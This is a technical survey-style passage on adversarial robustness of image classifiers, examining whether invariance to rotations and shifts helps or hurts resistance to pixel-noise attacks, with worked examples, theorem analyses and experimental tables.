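Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation*, observed that adversarial examples are usually sensitive to rotation and shifting, while normal pictures are mostly immune. A detector based on this difference caught nearly 99% of the examples from a leading attack. It caught about 70% when the attacker knew about the detector and the detector chose its transformations at random.

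Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tested an ordinary ImageNet network in the same way. They compared its predicted probabilities before and after a transformation, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The average values were:

| Pictures | Rotated by 10° | Shifted by one pixel in both directions |
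|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.204 | 0.030 |
| Attacked in one gradient step | 2.070 | 0.461 |
| Attacked in several gradient steps | 1.803 | 0.455 |
| Attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method | 3.043 | 2.618 |

Rotating a picture by 10 degrees changed the network's predictions 9 to 15 times as much for attacked pictures as for unaltered ones. The network was therefore much less invariant around attacked pictures, which is where the proof needs invariance.

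Some of this sensitivity may have a simpler cause. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the smallest perturbation that works, which tends to leave a picture just across the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the label again. Sensitivity also varied considerably around the averages. With a threshold chosen to separate attacked from unaltered pictures, the 10-degree rotation detected 96% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but only 52% of those made in several gradient steps, so around half of the latter were about as stable as natural pictures. The network also wasn't specially trained to resist rotation or noise, so we can't tell from these figures how far a robust network would depart from invariance.

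Data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the pictures, doesn't remove the problem. It rewards correct labels for the copies, and a network can produce those without treating every input and its rotated version alike. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) states that the learned function "will not be invariant in general". The paper's networks gave similar outputs for rotated copies of pictures like the ones they trained on. On unfamiliar kinds of picture, how much the outputs varied under rotation depended much more on the random seed.

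Moskalev and colleagues measured how much logits can change under rotation, using small networks trained on handwritten digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees. A network with invariance built into its weights was 94.6% accurate, and its logits didn't change when a digit was turned. A network that learned from rotated copies was 94.0% accurate, but its invariance error was 98.6. This error is half the squared length of the logit change, so if the figure is an average over pictures, a typical change had a length of about 14. The second network seemed to have learned separate features for each orientation that happened to lead to the same label.

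Blending the digits even slightly with pictures of clothing quickly spoiled the invariance learned from rotated copies, but didn't affect the built-in invariance. The blended digits lie slightly outside the training data, as adversarial examples do, though they aren't adversarial examples themselves. An attacker would choose the direction of the change more carefully.

Azulay and Weiss's earlier experiments with CIFAR-10 suggest the same. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that augmentation made networks more invariant to shifts mainly for pictures prepared like the training pictures, for example shrunk and placed on a black background. The networks showed no sign of having learned shift invariance in general. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), however, reports that learned rotation invariance extended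 mildly to unfamiliar data, though it still recommends equivariant designs where invariance is critical. Mild generalization is unlikely to be enough against an attacker who needs only one transformation that fools the classifier on each picture.

Averaging many networks can produce invariance for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this for infinitely wide networks trained on all transformed copies of each picture, when the transformations form a finite group, such as the four quarter-turns. The invariance holds at every stage of training. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of ordinary width.

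With suitable random starting weights, each network in an ensemble has a rotated counterpart that is equally likely to occur. If the training data contain every rotation, the two remain rotated copies of each other throughout training, so the average over all possible starting weights has no preferred orientation. Most individual networks remain asymmetric, and a real ensemble with a few members only approximates the exact result.

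Invariance on all inputs can be undesirable. If rotating any input by 30 degrees leaves a classifier's label unchanged, then six such rotations, or 180 degrees, must also leave it unchanged. The classifier would therefore give a 6 and a 9 the same label. Moskalev and colleagues left the 9s out of their digits to avoid this. A classifier that is invariant only on the data avoids the problem because it can keep the same label for upright digits tilted by up to 30 degrees without having to do so for larger rotations.

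### Rotations that can't be undone

The second condition holds for a quarter-turn of a square image, which moves every pixel without changing its value, and for cyclic shifts, which wrap around. An RT attacker's rotations and shifts lose information in two ways.

One reason is cropping. Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees about its centre pushes about 15% of it out of the frame, and shifting a CIFAR-10 picture by 3 pixels in both directions removes 18% of it. The usual definition of bilinear interpolation, in *TSS* (2020), for example, sets everything beyond the original frame to zero, so the gaps are black. Two pictures that differ only in the cropped parts become identical, and no inverse can tell them apart. An attacker can also add noise to the new black areas, which are always black in a transformed picture. The result isn't the transformed version of any picture, so invariance to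 the transformation gives no information about how the classifier will label it.

Cropping also makes the first condition impossible for a useful classifier to meet. Suppose that $f(Tz)=f(z)$ for every input $z$, where $T$ shifts the picture 3 pixels to the right and fills the gap with black. Eleven such shifts turn a picture 32 pixels wide entirely black, so the classifier must give every picture the label it gives an all-black one. Any network that can tell cats from dogs must therefore violate the condition on some inputs, and high stability on test pictures only means that the violations occur on other inputs.

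Interpolation also loses information inside the frame. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that rotating an image by some angle and then back doesn't restore the original, and that two successive rotations don't give the same image as a single rotation by the combined angle. From a rotated image, they could only compute lower and upper limits for the value of each pixel in the original.

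An extreme example in the 2022 study's grid is a shift of 1.5 pixels. Each new value is the average of two neighbours, so alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, become a uniform grey, except at the edges of the picture. Shifting the picture back does not restore the stripes. But the attacker can add faint one-pixel stripes after the shift, which no permitted noise on the original picture could have produced.

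Kamath and colleagues also filled the gaps with black, and gave each new pixel the value of the nearest old one. This avoids blending, but it copies some old pixels twice and drops others. Their remark about exact invariance therefore applies strictly to quarter-turns and other rearrangements of the pixels, and only approximately to the random rotations in their experiments. Tramèr and Boneh avoid this difficulty in their theory by treating a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that moves the most informative pixel to one of a fixed number of places (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels). Such a rearrangement doesn't change the size of the noise.

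### Rotations that change the size of the noise

A transformation may break the third condition even if it can be undone exactly. For example, a classifier could take the wind's eastward and northward speeds as its input $x$ and predict "strong" if $\|x\|_2>1$ and "weak" otherwise. A rotation changes the wind's direction but not its speed, so the classifier is exactly invariant to every rotation of every input, and every rotation can be undone exactly.

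The input $(1.1,0)$ counts as strong. An attacker who may change each number by 0.08 can lower the speed to 1.02 at best, by moving to $(1.02,0)$, and the label survives. After a turn of 45 degrees, the input is about $(0.778,0.778)$. Lowering both numbers by 0.08 gives

$$\|(0.698,0.698)\|_2\approx0.987$$

which is below 1, so the label changes. Any turn between about 19 and 71 degrees would be enough.

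Rotating the noise back shows which condition has failed. The noise added to the turned input was $(-0.08,-0.08)$, which becomes about $(-0.113,0)$ when turned back by 45 degrees, and its first number is then over the limit of 0.08 in size. The noise allowed by this limit forms a square, and when the square is turned by 45 degrees, its corners stick out of the original. An attacker who had to add the noise before turning the input, as in the definition of Schuchardt and colleagues, could never succeed here, because the speed couldn't fall below 1.02.

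Rotating a photograph moves colour values to other positions rather than mixing them in this way. A quarter-turn only rearranges the pixels, so the largest change stays the same. The example applies more directly to data made of coordinates, such as the positions of points on a scanned object. But interpolation causes a related problem in photographs.

When a picture that wraps around and has an even width is shifted by a quarter of a pixel, each new value is three quarters of one old value plus one quarter of its neighbour. The shift halves the strength of striped noise that is $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ in alternate columns, since $\tfrac34\epsilon-\tfrac14\epsilon=\tfrac12\epsilon$. Undoing the shift doubles it, so full-strength stripes added after the shift correspond to stripes of $2\epsilon$ on the original. Even a classifier that is exactly invariant to the shift would therefore need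 to withstand twice the usual budget on the original picture to be sure of surviving the composite attack.

More generally, let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which $T^{-1}$ can enlarge the noise. For an invariant classifier, pixel robustness at a budget of $\kappa\epsilon$ guarantees composite robustness at $\epsilon$. The value of $\kappa$ is 1 for a rearrangement of pixels, about 1.41 for the turned wind and 2 for the quarter-pixel shift. On a picture that wraps around, $\kappa$ is not finite for the half-pixel part of a 1.5-pixel shift, because that shift removes the stripes completely.

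### Pixel sensitivity at the transformed picture

A stability measure that is meant to predict composite robustness has to cover the noise term, and it has to do so at $T(x)$. It also has to compare that term with the margin left after the transformation. For a transformed picture $z=T(x)$ with true class $y$, which the network still classifies correctly, a suitable quantity is

$$r(z)=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(z)-f_j(z)}{\|\nabla(f_y-f_j)(z)\|_1}$$

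The numerator is the gap between the true class and a rival. The denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes of that gap over all colour values, because a pixel attacker can push every value in its most harmful direction at once. The ratio is roughly the pixel budget an attacker needs to change the label. A picture is vulnerable if $r(z)$ is below $\epsilon$ for any transformation the attacker may use, so its robustness depends on the smallest $r(z)$ over the whole grid.

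In the wind example, the speed minus 1 takes the place of the logit gap and is 0.1 both before and after the turn. The absolute slopes add up to 1 at $(1.1,0)$ and to about 1.41 after the 45-degree turn, so the ratio of the gap to this sum falls from 0.1 to 0.071. Only the second ratio is below the budget of 0.08, which correctly predicts that only the turned input is vulnerable. The logit change under rotation is zero throughout, so it can't be used to predict which input is vulnerable.

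Wang and colleagues use a closely related measure, CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around the picture instead of the slope at its centre. They argue that equivariance keeps this ratio the same for all rotated copies if the transformation preserves the length of the gradient, and give orthogonal matrices, which preserve $\ell_2$ length, as an example. Preserving $\ell_2$ length isn't enough for pixel attacks, because the relevant length is $\ell_1$. Turning the wind is an orthogonal transformation, but it changes the $\ell_1$ length by 41%.

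When a network's gradient is useless, $r$ makes the network look too robust, as a gradient-based attack does. Running a pixel attack on every transformed copy would be more reliable but would take more computation. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD on each of the 300 copies in the 2022 grid take 6,000 gradients per picture, while $r$ takes nine per copy, or 2,700 per picture.

The ratio would also give a composite attacker a better starting point than Worst-on-Worst, which ignores the noise when choosing the transformation. In the wind example, every angle leaves the same margin, so the margin gives Worst-on-Worst no basis for choosing 45 degrees over 0. If it leaves the input unrotated, the noise fails and the classifier looks robust, although rotating the input by 20 degrees first would have let the noise succeed.

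## Why would invariance shrink the margin against pixel attacks?

An invariant classifier has to give the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture, so it can't use evidence that is tied to one place. If that evidence withstood pixel noise better than the rest, losing it makes pixel attacks easier. This could explain the loss of robustness that Rowe and colleagues suspected but couldn't demonstrate in their experiment. They, Singla and colleagues, and Kamath and colleagues have each proved a theorem of this kind, for classifiers or data much simpler than real ones.

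"Margin" here means a distance between classes in input space, not a gap between logits. A linear classifier scores a picture $x$ with a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. If the weights are scaled so that $\|w\|_2=1$, the margin is the lowest score in one class minus the highest score in the other. When the decision boundary lies halfway between these two scores, every picture is at least half the margin away from it in $\ell_2$ distance.

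### A white dot and a black dot

Singla and colleagues consider pictures with $d$ pixels and circular shifts, which wrap around at the edges. A linear classifier must give every shifted copy of a training picture the same label as the original. They proved that it can do this only if the two classes don't overlap in brightness, measured by

$$f_{dc}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

which is $\sqrt d$ times the mean pixel value. The largest possible margin is then the gap between the classes in $f_{dc}$, however different the pictures are in other ways.

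The proof averages over the shifts. The average of all $d$ shifted copies of $x$ is a uniform picture with the mean brightness of $x$ everywhere, so the average score of the copies is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}w\cdot x^{s}=f_{dc}(w)\,f_{dc}(x)$$

where $x^s$ is $x$ shifted by $s$ places. The lowest score among the copies of one picture can't be above their average, and the highest score among the copies of another can't be below theirs. The margin between a darker picture $x_1$ and a brighter picture $x_2$ is therefore at most $f_{dc}(w)\,(f_{dc}(x_2)-f_{dc}(x_1))$. For weights of length 1, $f_{dc}(w)$ is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the weights are equal. The best classifier gives every pixel the same weight, so it sees nothing but mean brightness.

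Their example has one picture per class. Both are grey (0) except for one dot, which is white (1) in one picture and black (−1) in the other. Without shifts, the best classifier uses only the pixel with the dot, and the margin is 2. With all circular shifts, the two values of $f_{dc}$ are $1/\sqrt d$ and $-1/\sqrt d$, so the margin is $2/\sqrt d$. For a 28 by 28 pixel picture, the size of an MNIST digit, $d$ is 784 and the margin is about 0.071.

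The margin shrinks even more for a pixel attack, which may change every pixel at once. The pixel values of the white-dot picture add up to 1, so darkening each pixel by slightly more than $1/784\approx0.0013$ makes the sum negative and changes the label. The classifier that looks at a single pixel changes its label only when that pixel changes by 1. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.062, nearly 50 times the darkening needed.

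An RT attacker can shift by only 3 pixels in each direction, which gives the dot 49 possible positions. The best linear classifier spreads its weight equally over those 49 pixels. Its margin is $2/\sqrt{49}\approx0.29$, and a pixel attack needs a change of $1/49\approx0.020$, only a third of the usual budget. Limited invariance therefore shrinks the margin less than full invariance does, but in this example it still leaves the classifier open to pixel attacks within that budget.

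Real shifts also crop the image instead of wrapping it around. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares a vision transformer that is strictly invariant to cyclic shifts with one that keeps some positional information. The second was less robust to cyclic shifts, but the two behaved more similarly under cropped or interpolated shifts. The benefits of exact circular invariance therefore don't fully carry over to realistic shifts, and the same may be true of its costs.

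### Infinitely wide networks

Neural networks aren't linear, but Singla and colleagues found a case in which a very wide one draws a linear boundary. As the layers of a network grow wider, training it comes to resemble kernel regression. This method compares a new picture $z$ with each training picture through a fixed similarity function, the kernel, and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities. For a fully connected network with two layers and no biases, the kernel is

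$$k(z,x)=\frac1\pi\big(2\,z\cdot x\,(\pi-\varphi)+\|z\|\,\|x\|\sin\varphi\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $z$ and $x$.

The theorem applies only to two training pictures, $x$ with label 1 and its exact negative $-x$ with label −1. The network's output is then proportional to $k(z,x)-k(z,-x)$. The angle between $z$ and $-x$ is $\pi-\varphi$, which has the same sine as $\varphi$, so the sine terms cancel and the difference is $2\,z\cdot x$, which is linear in $z$. The margin for the two dots is 2, whatever the size of the picture.

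The convolutional version slides filters of $q$ values over the picture, wraps around at the edges and averages the results over all positions, which makes it exactly invariant to circular shifts. Its kernel averages $k$ over every pair of patches, one from each picture. The same cancellation gives

$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

Only the mean brightness of $z$ affects the sign, and the margin is again $2/\sqrt d$.

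The restriction to two opposite pictures matters because these networks use ReLU units, which turn a number $t$ into $\max(t,0)$. Since $\max(t,0)-\max(-t,0)=t$, subtracting the response to a picture's negative from the response to the picture removes the non-linear part. With other training pictures, the non-linear parts generally remain, and the network can use them to tell the classes apart.

The theorem also requires the mean of $x$ to differ from zero. If $x$ contains one white and one black dot, for instance, its mean is zero, and the convolutional network gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output, so it can't learn to tell them apart. The ReLU identity shows that this is true at any width. A network with biases or more layers doesn't have this limitation in general.

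### Shifting a code word

Kamath and colleagues took a different approach. They started from an earlier proof by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and pixel robustness can conflict, and changed the data so that shifts matter. The class $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

- The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p\ge\tfrac12$, and $-y$ otherwise.
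- Each weak feature $x_t$ follows a normal distribution with mean $2c_ty/\sqrt d$ and standard deviation 1.

The signs $c_1,\dots,c_d$ are 1 or −1 and form a word of a cyclic code. Every circular shift of such a word is also in the code, and any two different words disagree in at least a fixed fraction of places. A transformation shifts the weak features by some multiple of $m$ places and leaves $x_0$ in place. With $m=d/4$, the transformations resemble quarter-turns of a picture around its centre pixel.

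A single weak feature says almost nothing about the class, but adding them all up with the right signs gives the class about 97.7% of the time. A shift puts the signs out of line. With a suitable code and value of $p$, the best classifier for unshifted inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate on shifted ones. (The proof uses too small a variance at this point. With the correct one, the limit is about 69% when $p$ is close to ½, so the damage is greater than the paper states.)

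The pixel attacker may change each feature by $4/\sqrt d$. This is just enough to move the mean of every weak feature from $2c_ty/\sqrt d$ to $-2c_ty/\sqrt d$, where the other class has it. An attacked input of class 1 then looks exactly like an untouched input of class −1 with the same $x_0$. If the classifier labels the untouched one correctly, it must get the attacked one wrong. Each value of $x_0$ is at most $p/(1-p)$ times as likely in one class as in the other, so

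$$\text{error under attack}\ \ge\ \frac{1-p}{p}\times\text{accuracy without attack}$$

The attacker can do the same to shifted inputs. Theorem 2 of Kamath and colleagues follows, where spatial accuracy means accuracy on randomly shifted inputs:

- If accuracy under the pixel attack is at least $1-\eta$, spatial accuracy is at most $\eta p/(1-p)$.
- If spatial accuracy is at least $1-\eta$, accuracy under the pixel attack is at most $1-(1-p)(1-\eta)/p$.

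For $p=0.95$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bounds differ greatly depending on which accuracy is fixed. A classifier with 99% accuracy under attack could get at most 19% of shifted inputs right, but one with 99% spatial accuracy could still have up to 94.8% accuracy under attack.

The 19% bound describes a classifier that can't exist. An attacker can leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under attack is never higher than accuracy without an attack. Together with the inequality above, this means that accuracy under attack can't exceed $p$, so no classifier reaches 99% when $p=0.95$. A classifier that looks only at the sign of $x_0$ reaches 95% if $d$ is above 16, because the attacker then can't change that sign. This classifier is exactly invariant to shifts, so it is also 95% accurate on shifted inputs, even with noise added afterwards. Since 95% is the maximum under attack, it is also as robust to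 pixel attacks as any classifier can be on these data.

The 94.8% bound is only slightly below this ceiling of 95%. Its premise is hard to meet, since even a classifier given the shift in advance could reach only 99.2% at $p=0.95$. The conflict becomes severe when the strong feature is unreliable. At $p=0.5$, accuracy on shifted inputs and accuracy under attack can't add up to more than 100%, so a classifier that gets 80% of shifted inputs right gets at most 20% right under attack. At $p=0.95$, the same 80% limits accuracy under attack only to 95.8%, which is above the ceiling and so doesn't lower it.

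Theorem 2 therefore shows that raising accuracy above $p$ reduces pixel robustness, because a classifier can exceed $p$ only by using the weak features. The same bounds hold for unshifted inputs, so the loss of robustness is hard to attribute to invariance.

In this model, pixel robustness guarantees spatial accuracy. Shifting the code word changes the mean of each weak feature by 0 or $4/\sqrt d$, which is within the attacker's budget. A pixel attack can therefore imitate the effect of any shift on the data, so a classifier with accuracy $1-\eta$ under every such attack has at least that accuracy on shifted inputs. Kamath and colleagues use this observation in their supplement to prove a slightly weaker bound. The observation doesn't apply to photographs, where even a one-pixel shift usually changes pixel values by far more than a pixel attacker's budget allows.

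### Spreading the weight over every position

Rowe and colleagues used similar data to study the composite attack directly. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d-1$ weak features, each with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1. (They write $\eta$ for $\mu$.) Like Tramèr and Boneh, they model an RT transformation as a swap of the strong feature with a weak one. The strong feature can end up in any of $N$ positions, including its original one. The attacker then changes every feature by up to $2\mu$, which is enough to flip the sign of each weak feature's mean.

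By their Theorem 4.1, no linear classifier is right more than half the time against this attacker if $N=d/8$, $\mu\ge1/\sqrt d$ and $d\ge24$. The proof first derives the best linear defence. Weight on a position the strong feature can't reach only helps the attacker, who can turn the weak feature there against the classifier. Among the reachable positions, the attacker would move the strong feature to the one with the smallest weight, and could hide it in any position with no weight. The best defence therefore gives equal weight to all $N$ reachable positions and ignores the rest.

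This defence is invariant, because its score doesn't depend on where the strong feature ends up. It also dilutes that feature. With weights of 1, the strong feature contributes $1-2\mu$ after the noise if it points to the true class, and each of the other $N-1$ features contributes $-\mu$ on average. The mean score for the true class is

$$1-2\mu-\mu(N-1)=1-\mu(N+1)$$

When this is zero or negative, the true class gets a positive score at most half the time. The paper gives the correct mean, but there is a sign error two lines later, and the rest of the proof uses $N+3$ instead of $N+1$.

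The slip changes the threshold. With $\mu=1/\sqrt d$ and $N=d/8$, the corrected condition is

$$\frac d8+1\ \ge\ \sqrt d$$

which holds when $\sqrt d\ge4+2\sqrt2$, or $d\ge46.6$. The argument therefore needs $d\ge47$. At $d=24$ there are 3 reachable positions and $\mu$ is about 0.204, so the mean score is about 0.184. The two weak features give it a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. If the strong feature is always right ($p=1$), the defence wins about 55% of the time, so the theorem is false as stated. The same happens at $d=24$ for any $p$ above about 0.89.

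The conclusion still holds for large $d$, and a shorter argument shows this. Take any linear classifier, and let $a$ be the smallest absolute weight among its $N$ reachable positions. The attacker puts the strong feature at the position with that weight, so it contributes at most $a(1-2\mu)$. After the noise, a weak feature with weight $w_t$ contributes at most $-\mu|w_t|$ on average, and $N-1$ of these weights have absolute value at least $a$. The mean score is therefore at most $a\,(1-\mu(N+1))$, which can't be positive once $\mu(N+1)\ge1$.

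With 784 features, $N=49$ reachable positions and $\mu=1/28$, $\mu(N+1)$ is about 1.79, so the composite attacker defeats every linear classifier. Noise or swaps alone are much easier to resist. For $p=1$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature's original position is always right under noise alone, and one that sums all 784 features is right about 85% of the time under swaps alone. But the noise defence requires knowing where the strong feature is, and the swap defence relies on many weak features that the noise can reverse.

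### When position matters and when it doesn't

The dot and the strong feature lose their force in the same way. To change a linear classifier's label, a pixel attack needs a change per pixel of

$$\frac{\text{score}}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

where the score is measured from the decision boundary. Suppose that the evidence has size 1 and sits in one pixel. With all the weight on that pixel, the ratio is 1. With equal weight on $N$ pixels, the score stays the same, but the attacker can now use all $N$ of them, so the ratio falls to $1/N$. If the evidence is present in all $N$ pixels, however, the score also grows by a factor of $N$ and nothing is lost. A uniformly light picture and a uniformly dark one are as far apart for a shift-invariant linear classifier as for any other.

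This rule extends beyond shifts. Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, proved that if a linear classifier is invariant to a finite group of transformations, its output depends only on the average of a picture's transformed copies. For transformations that preserve $\ell_2$ length, such as quarter-turns and circular shifts, they also proved that building the invariance into a linear network gives the same classifier as training an ordinary linear network on all the transformed copies. In the linear case, data augmentation therefore shrinks the margin as much as built-in invariance does. Invariance changes nothing if each picture already equals the average of its copies.

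Chen and Zhu also have a result that seems to show the opposite. They compare two linear networks trained on the same original pictures, one invariant and the other not, and find that the invariant network's margin over all transformed copies is never smaller. The two-dot example shows how this is compatible with the theorem of Singla and colleagues. Both original pictures are at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary of the classifier that uses one pixel, but once the dot moves elsewhere, the score is 0 and the picture lies on the boundary. For the invariant classifier, every copy is at a distance of $1/\sqrt{784}\approx0.036$. Invariance makes a pixel attack on the original picture easier and a composite attack harder, though a distance of 0.036 gives little protection.

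Discarding evidence can also be harmless because the evidence was fragile. If the code word of Kamath and colleagues contains as many 1s as −1s, a linear classifier that is invariant to every shift must give all the weak features the same weight, so their contributions cancel on average. The classifier can then use only $x_0$, which the attacker can't change. Here invariance removes the evidence that a pixel attack exploits, whereas in the other two models it weakens the one feature that would have resisted the attack.

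Wang and colleagues use a theorem to argue that symmetry helps against pixel attacks. These results don't contradict the theorem, which shows that a classifier meeting its conditions is equally robust at every transformed copy of a picture, though not necessarily very robust at any of them. The mean-brightness classifier meets the conditions and is equally fragile at every shifted copy of the dot. Wang and colleagues still conclude that equivariant networks have tighter robustness guarantees, which doesn't follow from equal slopes.

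### What a non-linear classifier can do

For the two dots, most of the lost margin is due to linearity. A white dot and a black dot in different places are $\sqrt2$ apart, and an invariant classifier has to put its boundary somewhere between them. Invariance alone therefore reduces the largest possible margin from 2 to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, for pictures of any size. The margin falls further, to 0.071, only if the classifier is also linear.

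A simple non-linear rule achieves the full $\sqrt2$. It adds the largest pixel value to the smallest and predicts "white" if the result is positive. Moving the dot changes neither value. For the white dot, the sum is 1, and the shortest change that removes it lowers the dot and one background pixel by a half each. The three classifiers compare as follows, with $d=784$ and pixel values from −1 to 1:

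| Classifier | $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary | Change per pixel needed | The same two after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean brightness | 0.036 | 0.0013 | 0.036 and 0.0013 |
| Largest plus smallest value | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 and 0.5 |

This rule combines two max filters, which Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Group-invariant max filtering*. A max filter compares a fixed template with every transformed copy of the picture and keeps the best match. A convolutional layer followed by max pooling over the whole picture does this for shifts. The maximum depends on only one match at a time, whereas averaging lets the attacker add up tiny changes in hundreds of pixels. The paper also proves that, for a finite group of length-preserving transformations, a large enough collection of random max filters very probably preserves the distances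 between pictures up to constant factors, when transformed copies count as the same picture.

Those factors may be poor, however. Tsoukanis (2026), in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*, shows that a broad class of invariant functions can't shrink distances by more than some fixed factor, as long as they give different outputs to any two pictures that aren't transformed copies of each other. The class includes invariant ReLU networks without biases, but the proof doesn't give the size of the factor. Tsoukanis also calculated that, for inputs of 784 numbers, a large number of random max filters that ignore the sign of each number stretch some distances about 37 times as much as others. The paper also cites a proof that ReLU followed by sum pooling, which differs from average pooling only in scale, has no such fixed limit in expectation over random weights.

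Singla and colleagues found data on which invariance seems to help. In one experiment, one class contained sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies and the other contained waves with even frequencies. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so it doesn't change its class. With 50 waves in each class, an attack needed an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.272 to fool a shift-invariant convolutional network and 0.129 to fool a fully connected one. All these waves have a mean of zero, so by the linear theorem, no linear classifier can separate their shifted copies. The convolutional network must have used something non-linear. For example, a max filter with a cosine as its template measures the strength of that frequency wherever the wave starts.

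These theorems don't rule out a deep network that is both invariant and robust on photographs. Yang and colleagues built a classifier from distances between pictures, which can be made invariant by measuring the distance to the nearest transformed copy of a picture in each class. With circular shifts or quarter-turns, this version is robust up to $r$ as long as copies from different classes stay at least $2r$ apart. They measured the gap between classes only for untransformed pictures, and some shifted or rotated copies may be closer together. Like the original, the invariant classifier shows only that a robust solution could exist.

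Training doesn't necessarily find the robust solution even when one exists. Singla and colleagues trained a shift-invariant convolutional network on the two dots, where a margin of $\sqrt2$ was possible, but a perturbation of size only about $1/\sqrt d$ fooled it. The theory predicts this distance for a linear invariant classifier, although real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

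## Do trained networks lose pixel robustness as they become more invariant?

Several experiments have found that trained networks lose pixel robustness as they become more invariant. But the more invariant networks usually also differed from the others in design or accuracy, and in one comparison a drop in ordinary accuracy is large enough to account for the whole loss of robustness. In contrast, a 2025 study reports that networks with built-in symmetry resist pixel attacks far better than ordinary ones, though its attacks may have been too weak to establish that.

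### More shift invariance, less robustness

The cleanest experiment by Singla and colleagues changes shift invariance within a single network design. The network slides 1,000 filters, each as large as an MNIST digit, over the picture and averages each filter's responses over all positions. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, and the network is an ordinary fully connected one. Circular padding adds positions and raises the shift consistency:

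| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency (%) | 18.1 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 97.8 |

The researchers then attacked all eight networks with ten steps of PGD. The more consistent networks were less robust under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Consistency barely changes until the padding exceeds 12 pixels, so most of the evidence comes from the networks with the most padding.

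All eight networks have the same number and size of filters, which rules out many other explanations. But padding also increases the number of positions over which the network averages. A network that kept each filter's strongest response, as a max filter does, would be just as invariant and might lose less robustness, so the experiment measures the robustness lost with only one way of making a network invariant.

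Singla and colleagues also compared quite different designs. In every row of this table, the networks on the left were more robust to pixel attacks, with shift consistency in brackets where they give it:

| Data | More robust | Less robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Fully connected networks (16–21%) | Convolutional networks with exact shift invariance |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected networks | ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks |
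| CIFAR-10 | A sparse fully connected network (29%), AlexNet (35%) | ResNets (over 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Newer convolutional networks (over 85%) |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers (78% and 84%) | Two large ResNets (87% and 88%) |

The pattern is consistent, but these networks differ in much more than shift invariance. AlexNet is older and shallower than a ResNet, and a vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the more invariant networks were also more accurate on unmodified images, perhaps because they used faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. Singla and colleagues checked one rival explanation, that batch normalization (a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values) causes the weakness. AlexNet was also much more robust than VGG networks without batch normalization, so batch normalization can't fully explain the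 weakness.

None of these networks had adversarial training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network usually has almost no accuracy at the full pixel budget, so the comparisons mostly show how quickly accuracy falls at smaller budgets. A difference between two such networks may not hold for networks trained to resist noise.

### When shifts do no harm

Invariance made a network more robust on the data set of sine and cosine waves, where the two classes differ only in frequency. Singla and colleagues paired it with a second artificial data set, in which each class consists of random vectors at right angles to one another. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance that an attack needed to fool each network:

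| Data | Examples per class | Fully connected | Shift-invariant convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

The researchers designed the two sets so that shifts add new directions to one but not the other. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted copies of a class point in no new directions. The shifted copies of one random vector can span all 2,000 dimensions of the space, and the classifier has to fit its boundary around all of these copies.

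A further test separated the effect of the number of directions from that of the distance between the classes. Every vector in a class shared a common component of size $p$, which kept the classes apart however many vectors they contained. As $p$ rose from 0 to 0.3, the distance needed to fool a fully connected network rose from 0.060 to 0.170 with 200 vectors per class, and from 0.106 to 0.181 with 50. At the largest $p$, the number of vectors hardly mattered. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies bring the classes closer together. Photographs probably lie between the two artificial data sets, but these tests don't show how close they are to either.

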